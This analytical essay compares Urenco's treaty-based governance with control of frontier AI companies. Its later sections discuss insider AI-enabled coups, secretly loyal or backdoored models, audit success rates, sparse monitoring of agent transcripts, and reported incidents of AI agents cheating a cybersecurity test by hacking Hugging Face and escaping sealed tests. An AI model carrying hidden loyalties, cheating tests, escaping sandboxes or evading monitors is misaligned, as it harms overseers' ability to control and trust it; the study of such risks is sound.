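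The proposed rights also made Urenco harder to sell. Interested buyers and officials representing the British and German shareholders told the Dutch that the rights would put buyers off. In October 2013 Hibbs and Rengifo thought the governments might reach an agreement the following month, but no sale followed. The buyers' objections plausibly contributed, since few investors would pay full price for a company whose directors three governments could remove. They can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch minister later blamed the German shareholders for the deadlock.

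### Britain's request of June 2026

In November 2024 the British government said it was exploring ways to make its own fuel for military reactors again. The statement, UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), promised that this would respect the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the halt Britain had announced in 1995 to producing material for weapons. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked for its help.

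British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962 and has relied on the United States since. But the United States ended its own production in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can make it, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* explains. Britain therefore wants to make weapons-grade uranium itself, using technology it developed with two countries that have no nuclear weapons. It says it will use the uranium as fuel.

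The panel, a group of independent nuclear experts, concluded that the treaties don't prevent this. The Almelo ban on weapons-grade uranium covers production for nuclear weapons, not for submarine fuel. The rule against helping countries without nuclear weapons doesn't apply to help for Britain, which already has them. Safeguards would still apply to Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in England, but Britain's agreement with the IAEA is voluntary and lets it withdraw military material from inspection. The panel thought the other partners would be unlikely to approve military production at the existing plant. Britain could instead build a separate plant, because Article III restricts only commercial enrichment outside the partnership.

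A provision in Article IV, which the panel didn't discuss, may be harder to reconcile with the British plan. It forbids the governments to use information they received under the treaty for anything other than the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". A military plant outside Urenco is hard to describe as part of a commercial collaboration, so Britain might need either its partners' agreement or a way to build the plant without using information covered by the article.

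The Dutch foreign minister told parliament in a letter on the day of Urenco's announcement that, when the partners founded the company, Britain had reserved the right to use its technology for national defence (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). He added that Urenco had to cooperate, that its involvement was compatible with international law, and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

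A documented reservation would answer the objection based on Article IV, but the treaty's main articles don't contain one, and the panel could not tell whether anyone had recorded one at the time. The letter also didn't cite a source for Urenco's duty to cooperate. The duty to fill orders from partner countries is a possible basis, but it comes from an article about commercial enrichment. According to a memo sent with the letter, the government couldn't publish further details because of the nature of the subject, so outsiders can't check the legal argument.

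Germany said less, and its government had made no public statement by July. The panel suggested that the government faced less pressure to comment because private utilities held the German shares. taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* reported that the government gave parliament a partial answer in August. The government said Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany for its military fuel, but did not say whether Urenco's research subsidiary in Gronau would supply services or knowledge. RWE and E.ON declined to comment on the plans of a company in which they held only a minority stake.

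The Treaty of Almelo requires unanimity only for decisions that it gives to the Joint Committee, so Germany may not be able to veto the project, although opposition politicians and anti-nuclear groups argued that it could. Exports need the committee's consent when they leave the three countries, which a transfer to a British plant wouldn't do. If Urenco itself built a major new installation as part of the collaboration, Germany could refuse to approve the site. If the British government built a separate military plant, there would probably be no committee decision for Germany to veto.

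The partners have a better chance of blocking the project through ETC, because a new plant would need its centrifuges. The Cardiff treaty protects Urenco's and Orano's right to buy centrifuges for their own enrichment business, but the panel concluded that this right wouldn't cover a British military plant, so the partners could try to stop the supply through votes inside ETC. Orano's half of ETC gives France considerable weight, but France is unlikely to object because it already uses ETC machines to make fuel for its own naval reactors.

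The panel included Germany among the countries that could instruct their representatives to vote against supplying Britain. This would be harder for Germany than for the Netherlands, because the Dutch state can act as a shareholder itself, whereas the German government would have to persuade the utilities or find a legal means to compel them. Private ownership didn't reduce Germany's power on the Joint Committee, but it weakened Germany's position in a dispute that the treaty didn't cover and that shareholders could decide.

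In November 2026 German newspapers reported that the federal government planned to buy the utilities' third of Urenco. Bauchmüller, Hulverscheidt and Ismar, in *Nukleare Abschreckung*, cited insiders and a late addition to the 2027 budget that set aside €4 billion for stakes in energy companies. They described the purchase as a way for Germany to take part in modernising Britain's nuclear deterrent. Deutschlandfunk's *Militärische Bedeutung* (2026) reported that the economics ministry would not comment.

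Mona Neubaur, the minister responsible for nuclear supervision in the state where the Gronau plant stands, said the reports stunned her. Wyputta (2026) reported in *Atomare Rüstung* that she objected to spending so much to support Urenco's shift from energy towards military work. If the purchase goes ahead, states will own all of Urenco for the first time. The German government would gain shareholder votes that it could use to resist Britain's plan, but the reports suggest that it would be buying the shares to support it.

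This is the closest Urenco's partners have come to a public test of whether they would stop one of their own governments from using the technology as it wished, and so far they have not stopped it. A European enrichment expert told Hibbs and Rengifo in 2013 that if a shareholder tried to sway the committees on a security matter, "the Netherlands would say no". Thirteen years later, an allied shareholder made such a request, and the Dutch government accepted it. The case is a weak guide to how the partners would treat a hostile member, because Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1970 and the treaty's drafters wrote its main weapons rule with that in mind.

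### What supervisors could see inside the company

The best-developed checks at Urenco are on uranium. The IAEA verifies the use of nuclear material at all four enrichment sites, as do Euratom in Germany and the Netherlands and national nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States. A manager who diverted uranium, or secretly enriched it beyond the declared level, would have to deceive inspectors who don't work for Urenco and, in most cases, don't answer to the host government. These inspections restrain insiders in the same way whether a ministry or a utility owns the shares.

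Knowledge is much harder to track than uranium. The Almelo secrecy rules did not stop A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from stealing centrifuge designs in the 1970s. Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used the technology in secret nuclear programmes. Hibbs and Rengifo also mention a theft by agents of Iraq. The governments tightened security afterwards, and since at least the mid-1990s they have shared a system for protecting information, with help from police and counterintelligence agencies.

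The Cardiff treaty added a procedure for leaks. If classified information goes missing, or there is reasonable suspicion that an unauthorised person has seen it, the responsible national agency must promptly tell the Quadripartite Committee and the other countries' agencies. It then investigates and reports its findings and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. A government must therefore disclose even an embarrassing failure to its partners, but only if someone notices the leak. The country where the leak happened also investigates it, so the procedure would be least reliable if that country's government were involved.

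Governments knew less about the company's other activities. When German members of parliament asked what Urenco had enriched, to what level and for whom, the government gave the limit for Gronau, where uranium may leave the plant at no more than 5% enrichment. It said it either lacked further details, especially about the British and Dutch plants, or had to protect them as commercial or security secrets. Parliament could therefore learn little about plants that its own government helped to supervise, though the answer doesn't show what Germany's representative on the Joint Committee knew in private.

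The research subsidiary is a more troubling example. The state ministry that regulates the Gronau plant told taz in August 2026 that it did not know how far Urenco or its research arm was involved in the British project, and that the research arm was outside its nuclear supervision. A local campaigner concluded that nobody was checking whether the researchers had already begun military work, though the Joint Committee could have known and kept quiet. Even so, inspectors who count uranium might not notice if an executive reassigned engineers to a new design.

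For that kind of misconduct, the company depended mainly on its own controls. Urenco has a code of conduct and a "Speak-Out" procedure that employees can use to report illegal acts or breaches of its rules. Those reports would go to the company itself, and the treaty doesn't give staff a way to take a complaint to the Joint Committee.

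## Who controls the companies that build frontier AI?

Private companies build most frontier AI. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold enough votes to choose most or all of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body with a public mission chooses all or most of the directors. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within days.

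### Private computers and private models

"Private" here means no state owns the company, even if its shares trade on a stock exchange. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, sorted a dataset of large AI computing systems by owner. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The true private share may be higher, because companies publish less about their systems than public bodies do.

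Spending since then suggests that the private share hasn't shrunk. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies also produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025.

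These figures cover both the owners of the machines and the companies that train models on them, which are often different. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, even if it doesn't use all of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Governments can rent private machines in the same way. Several countries could therefore jointly own a frontier cluster while a private tenant decides what to train on it.

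### Founders who outvote everyone else

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. In 2025 he had about 13% of the economic interest but 61% of the votes, because his special shares carry ten votes each. The board could vote to dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. A lawsuit filed in October 2026 and pending in Delaware's Court of Chancery concerns a reorganisation of Meta's shares meant to preserve his control, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

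Alphabet, which owns Google, has a similar share structure but different leadership. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes but roughly a tenth of the economic interest. Neither is chief executive. Sundar Pichai has that job, and the head of Google DeepMind, which builds the company's frontier models, reports to him. An executive who misused Google's AI would therefore have superiors who could dismiss him. Each founder holds only about a quarter of the votes, so the two would have to agree to win a contested vote without other shareholders.

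Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his space company, SpaceX, before SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*). Investors paid $75 billion for shares in the listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) but got little say over the board. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the directors, and these rights have no end date (Riddick, *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist*). The listing concentrated power with Musk, who is also the chief executive. Before the merger with xAI, he had about 42% of SpaceX's economic interest and nearly 80% of its votes.

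Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each control a majority of the shareholder votes and run the company day to day. A treaty partner therefore couldn't rely on shareholders to restrain management at either company, because the same man controls the votes and the management. Urenco's private shareholders, by contrast, can't outvote the governments and don't run the plants.

### Private ownership in China

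Chinese frontier developers are mostly private too, though the state is closer to some of them. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and company records from early 2025 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. A partnership of its senior managers can nominate a simple majority of the directors, whom the shareholders then elect.

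Zhipu, which builds the GLM models, started at Tsinghua University, a state institution, and took money from several local-government funds before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The stake, a form of golden share, gave the firm the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

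The third premise in the argument about joint ownership, that private companies build frontier AI, therefore holds in both leading countries. But private ownership is a weaker guide to who controls a company in China, where the government has many ways to pressure companies in which it owns no shares.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest listing on record. According to its prospectus, two groups share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder decisions, including the election of the other three directors.

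Neither of these special shares has any economic value. The founders' economic interest comes from their ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 240 million for each founder, or 1.7 billion in total. At the listing price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including those it may still have to issue. The founders' combined economic interest was about 13% on the first measure and 9% on the second.

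Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint 50.1% share, so four of them can direct all of it, although those four own only about 7% of the outstanding shares. Sofidif gave France similar control over a joint share in Eurodif. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's.

The share held jointly by Anthropic's seven founders lapses only after the group has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If only three remained, two of them could direct its votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their votes through the joint share.

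Amazon and Google, both outside investors, each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, but their shares generally have no votes. Each stake is about five times the size of the one owned by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two companies also rent Anthropic much of its computing capacity, and their influence comes from these supply contracts, not from any right to choose directors.

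NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot themselves dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, but can elect and remove their own directors. If the other three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. If one refused, the trust could replace that director and try again.

An empty board seat makes this harder. On 7 October, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The other three directors included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The rules then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own job.

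The trust may not have final control either. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees support them. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on a few matters and lapses when the founders' share does. As of early October, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust, so outsiders couldn't check how a large majority of shareholders might change or dissolve it.

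Trustees also know less than managers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily business. They therefore depend on what directors and executives tell them. The four trustees in October, with a fifth place vacant, were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them works at the company. They have reputations of their own and no shares to lose, which gives them some protection against pressure.

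The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founders' share, but the company added one in a later draft. Its lawyers arranged for the share to be in place just before the listing, so that Anthropic would count as a "controlled company" from its first day. Stock exchange rules exempt controlled companies from some requirements, including the rule that the committee that nominates directors consist of independent members. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

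Seven founders are a better safeguard than one if they are willing to disagree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the LLC with Musk's position at SpaceX, because Amodei needs at least three colleagues to carry a vote. An opinion column, NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, doubts that this will matter much in practice. The seven left OpenAI together, share the same view of AI's dangers and are each worth about $20 billion on paper. Both points seem right. A founder who planned something plainly criminal would have six potential witnesses, but one who persuaded the others that their mission required extreme measures might meet little resistance.

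### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business that could take investment. In October 2025 it turned this business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic has the same legal form. OpenAI's original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the OpenAI corporation's directors and can remove them. At the time of the change, the foundation held about 26% of the economic interest, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later fundraising will have changed these figures.

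The company's board can dismiss Altman, and the foundation can dismiss the board. In October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so no shareholder can vote them out. If the directors trusted an executive who was deceiving them, the foundation's oversight would add little to the board's.

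In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but said the listing might take a while. It was then "technically under the control of a nonprofit", according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that it was also discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration.

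| Company | Holder | Economic interest | Votes or appointment rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | about 26% (October 2025) | appoints and removes all directors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 27% (October 2025) | appoints no directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects four of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | about 13% of outstanding shares | 50.1% of general votes, plus those of their ordinary shares |
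| Anthropic | Amazon and Google | more than 9% each of outstanding shares | generally none |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | roughly 10% | just over 50% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 13% (2025) | about 61% (2025) |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 42% (before the xAI merger) | nearly 80% (before the xAI merger) |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the nonprofit board's six members had voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors who did not work at the company. They had the authority to do so, since investors had no votes and Altman had no special shares.

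Four days later, Altman was set to return. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Only one of the four directors who had removed Altman kept a seat.

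The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any colleague who wanted to follow him. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so a large part of OpenAI could have started again there. Employees also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed.

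The directors could have kept their legal control, but the company would have had few staff left. Most of its value lay in people who could resign.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, though not the full report. The investigators concluded that trust between Altman and the earlier board had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. They found that the earlier board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had also failed to foresee how badly the decision would destabilise the company.

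More came out through a lawsuit in which Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to have Altman removed and to undo the company's conversion into a business. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. Much of his evidence had come from another executive, Mira Murati, and he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, so the verdict didn't settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

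Sutskever's testimony makes the episode look more like a problem of information than a sudden quarrel. The outside directors depended on two senior executives to tell them what a third was doing. The directors then gave staff almost no explanation for the dismissal. If they had shown employees strong evidence of serious wrongdoing, fewer might have signed the letter, and the dismissal might have lasted. The case is therefore weak evidence that staff would protect a leader they knew was planning a power grab, though it does show that staff can defeat a board they don't trust.

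Employees can also use their power against the chief executive. Zuckerberg's votes protect him from his board, but his engineers can still quit, and a mass resignation over an unlawful order could stop him even if no director could. There is no publicly known case of this at a frontier AI company yet. Investors are a less promising check. At OpenAI they had no votes but still helped bring back a chief executive whom the board had judged untrustworthy, largely because they thought the business would be worth more with him.

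The Dutch government wanted to secure the power to dismiss a manager before it sold its shares in Urenco. That power might work better at an enrichment plant than it did at OpenAI. A dismissed manager can't take the centrifuges with him, and because the Treaty of Almelo limits outside enrichment, engineers who left with him would have few lawful places in the three countries to rebuild the business. The owners of a frontier AI cluster could rely on a similar power only if rival companies couldn't offer departing staff another cluster and access to the same models.

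## How could insiders of an AI company seize power, and who would notice?

Anyone who plans a coup needs other people to carry it out. The leader of an AI company might one day replace those people with AI systems that obey the leader, openly or in secret. No public evidence shows that anyone has tried this, and AI can't yet do most of the work. If someone did try, employees and outside experts working inside the company would be most likely to notice. Shareholders, directors and officials would mostly see what the executives chose to show them.

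### A coup without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in an April 2025 Forethought report that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order or warn somebody. They argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. If robots and drones replaced soldiers, whoever commanded the machines wouldn't have to persuade anyone to obey.

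This step assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that is cheap enough to run in bulk. The three estimate that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. Armies and governments would also have to hand their work over to AI, and Forethought expects military competition to encourage this. An army wouldn't need to automate completely, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

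Some AI systems might be openly loyal to company leaders. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The system would then obey an order to give the next model a secret loyalty, because doing so might be legal.

If insiders secretly trained an AI model to be loyal to them, each model could pass that loyalty on as it helped to train its successor, until a government or an army bought one. This assumes that AI does most of the development work, that the loyalty survives later training and that the buyer's tests miss it. In April 2025, Forethought judged that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it still took a lot of human technical work.

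The last step is to control access to the strongest models. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or weapons design. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of these models, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows him down, while other staff lost access. If AI had begun to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a huge gap in ability.

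An executive with that kind of lead might hack a military's autonomous weapons or have robots build new ones in secret. In Forethought's most extreme company scenario, a firm replaces all its employees and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. This route doesn't depend on the military having bought any AI, but it would take robots far better than today's.

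### Rivals, soldiers and reluctant engineers

Several companies train frontier models, so one executive wouldn't control them all. A government could use one company's model to check another's work, and a loyalty planted in one company's model probably wouldn't exist in its rivals' models. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but it expects the field to shrink as training costs rise and AI speeds up research at whichever company is ahead. Competition limits the danger as long as the companies' models stay close in capability, because an executive whose model was only slightly better than the others would be poorly placed to take over a country.

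A company also has no army, and the police can arrest its chief executive. Forethought's reply depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, such as military units that run without people or weapons factories with no human staff. So there is good reason to doubt that an executive could seize a major state alone in the next few years. There is less reason for doubt if officials help him. One scenario needs no robots, but relies on soldiers trusting an AI system that advises the whole military. A group of senior officers hacks the system and uses it to tell everyone else that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded.

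AI has become much better at hacking since Forethought wrote. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's models got into the real systems of outside organisations from supposedly sealed tests. These incidents show that AI systems can break into real targets, though not that they could take control of an army's weapons. They are also poor evidence that an executive could rely on such systems to follow a plan, because the developers hadn't intended either attack.

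Staff are the most immediate obstacle to a takeover by insiders. OpenAI's employees helped reverse a decision by its board in 2023, and engineers who discovered a plot could resign or go to the police. But AI companies need people for less and less of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour.

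People also review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. Staff read about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million.

Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems with goals of their own, but an executive who wanted no witnesses would benefit from the same change. They found that people still set the general direction of research and decide whether to take major steps such as releasing a model. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is a disobedient AI, but much less so if it is a chief executive, who is one of the people making those decisions.

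### The founders' own warnings

Leaders of AI companies have worried about one another for years. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, while the four were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. He reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". He also asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

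Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the emails public. They show that the founders distrusted one another while bargaining over control, but do not show that any of them planned a takeover. They also show that people inside the company saw the shareholding structure as a safety question well before the technology was powerful.

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay is more specific about what the companies could do. The passage quoted by Axios lists their large data centres, their frontier models, their expertise and, in some cases, their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. His example of misuse was a company using its products to "brainwash" those users. Such brainwashing would not require military robots, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion until late in the process. Amodei also said in an interview quoted by Fortune that there was "a certain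 randomness" in who ended up leading these companies. If so, the public has little reason to rely on the good character of their leaders, including Amodei.

### How well auditors find hidden loyalties

Lab experiments have deliberately trained secret loyalties into small models. In the most relevant one, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of three open models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the model encouraged it in about 70% of test conversations. It almost never did so for a different politician, and it answered everyday questions nearly as it had before the training.

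They then tried to expose the loyalty with five methods of questioning and an automated auditing agent, none of which had access to the model's internals. They told some auditors only that a model might be hiding something, and told others the politician's name or the situation in which the loyalty appeared.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. It used 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 behaviours that it usually denied when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and others were as mild as constant flattery. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

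| Experiment | What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | No name for the politician | 0% of answers to direct tests |
| Lamerton and Roger | The politician's name | 0 to 17% of answers, depending on model and method |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat with the model | 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the most effective extra tool | 58.0% of investigations |
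| Sheshadri and colleagues | Various tools, on the hardest group of models | 22.2% of investigations |

The 17% in Lamerton and Roger's experiment is more encouraging than it looks, because it is the share of single answers that revealed the loyalty (five out of thirty), and an auditor who suspected the right person could keep asking. The untrained models produced no such answers in the same tests. Fairly few people at an AI company are powerful enough to arrange a secret loyalty, so auditors could test the names one by one. They would still have to guess when the loyalty appears, and in a further set of models no more than one answer in thirty revealed it.

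Checking the training data worked better. An AI reviewer read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated how worrying each conversation was. Planted conversations made up 5 of the 7 with the highest rating in the first mixture, 3 of 5 in the second, which had less planted material, and 1 of 3 in the third, which had the least. Finding one planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But the auditor needs the real training data, which the suspect may control. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could get past this check.

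In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped an AI investigator less overall than improved ways of questioning the model. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might find more. People have done better in at least one case, a 2025 exercise cited by Sheshadri and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another exercise, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

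None of these experiments matches the most important case, in which a frontier company's leaders hide a loyalty in its best model. The experiments used smaller models and cruder loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's models often failed to show their loyalty in longer automated conversations, which made them harder to catch but also less useful to a plotter. However, the auditors knew they were looking for something, and nobody at the company was obstructing them.

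An AI model in public use has already shown behavior that looks a little like personal loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This was probably xAI's Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. The searches alone don't show that anyone intended this behavior. Users noticed them because they were visible on screen.

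### What owners, directors and officials would see

Shareholders would probably not notice insiders seizing power. A model secretly loyal to those insiders could answer customers' questions as well as any other, so sales wouldn't suffer. Financial auditors could confirm that the company had paid for its computing, but they wouldn't normally examine what each program used it for.

Directors can ask for much more information, if they know what to ask for. In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors relied on two executives for their evidence against Altman. If a chief executive replaced most of his senior staff with AI systems, his board would have fewer people who could give it such evidence.

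Governments depend heavily on what companies tell them. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies report on the automation of their research voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own measures. They propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, write a common standard for these reports. Officials could also test a model before buying it, but they would face the same difficulties as the auditors in the experiments and might have weaker AI than the company does.

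Testing the finished model is also a poor way to find out what happened while the company was making it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of the evaluators inside the companies, but the point is sound and applies to executives as well as to badly behaved models. A plotter has to give instructions to a person or an AI system, and those instructions might be the clearest evidence of the plot.

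Employees are the most likely to notice, provided the plotter can't delete a warning message or dismiss whoever reads it. Ordinary security planning often focuses on less powerful insiders. The threat table in *AI Integrity* (2026) describes an insider who has direct access to training systems and data but is limited by his own access and expertise. This description fits an angry engineer better than a chief executive, who can change the controls.

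To guard against senior executives, Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code used to build a model. It also suggests multi-party authorisation, which requires several people to agree before anyone can use a model without safeguards. These measures slow down ordinary work, so an executive who wanted to remove them could plausibly cite the delays as the reason.

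### Rules, evaluators and the White House accord

Claude has a rule against helping anyone seize power, even Anthropic. This could matter a great deal once AI does most of the research, because the systems a plotter needed might refuse to help. Forethought recommends a rule of this kind, and would like AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

But the rule only protects against someone who has to use the model as trained. Companies also make "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards, which researchers need for legitimate work. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used a helpful-only version of Claude in building their experiment. Staff also routinely retrain models, and any retraining could weaken the rule. An executive who can obtain or order such a version doesn't need to persuade the public version of Claude.

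Outside evaluators are a newer check. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its own risk assessments.

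The terms are fairly strong. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them and has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove information such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

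Six people can't read much of the output of 30,000 agents. They would help against a disloyal executive mainly by giving employees someone to tell who doesn't report to him. METR could then publish a warning that the company couldn't suppress. But the arrangement is voluntary, and an executive with something to hide could end it or keep the evaluators away from a sensitive project. If he did so abruptly, that would at least be visible.

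Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that firms in this role shouldn't have other major business with the labs they assess.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the assessors credible but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. In October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety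 gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If so, evaluators would learn much less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

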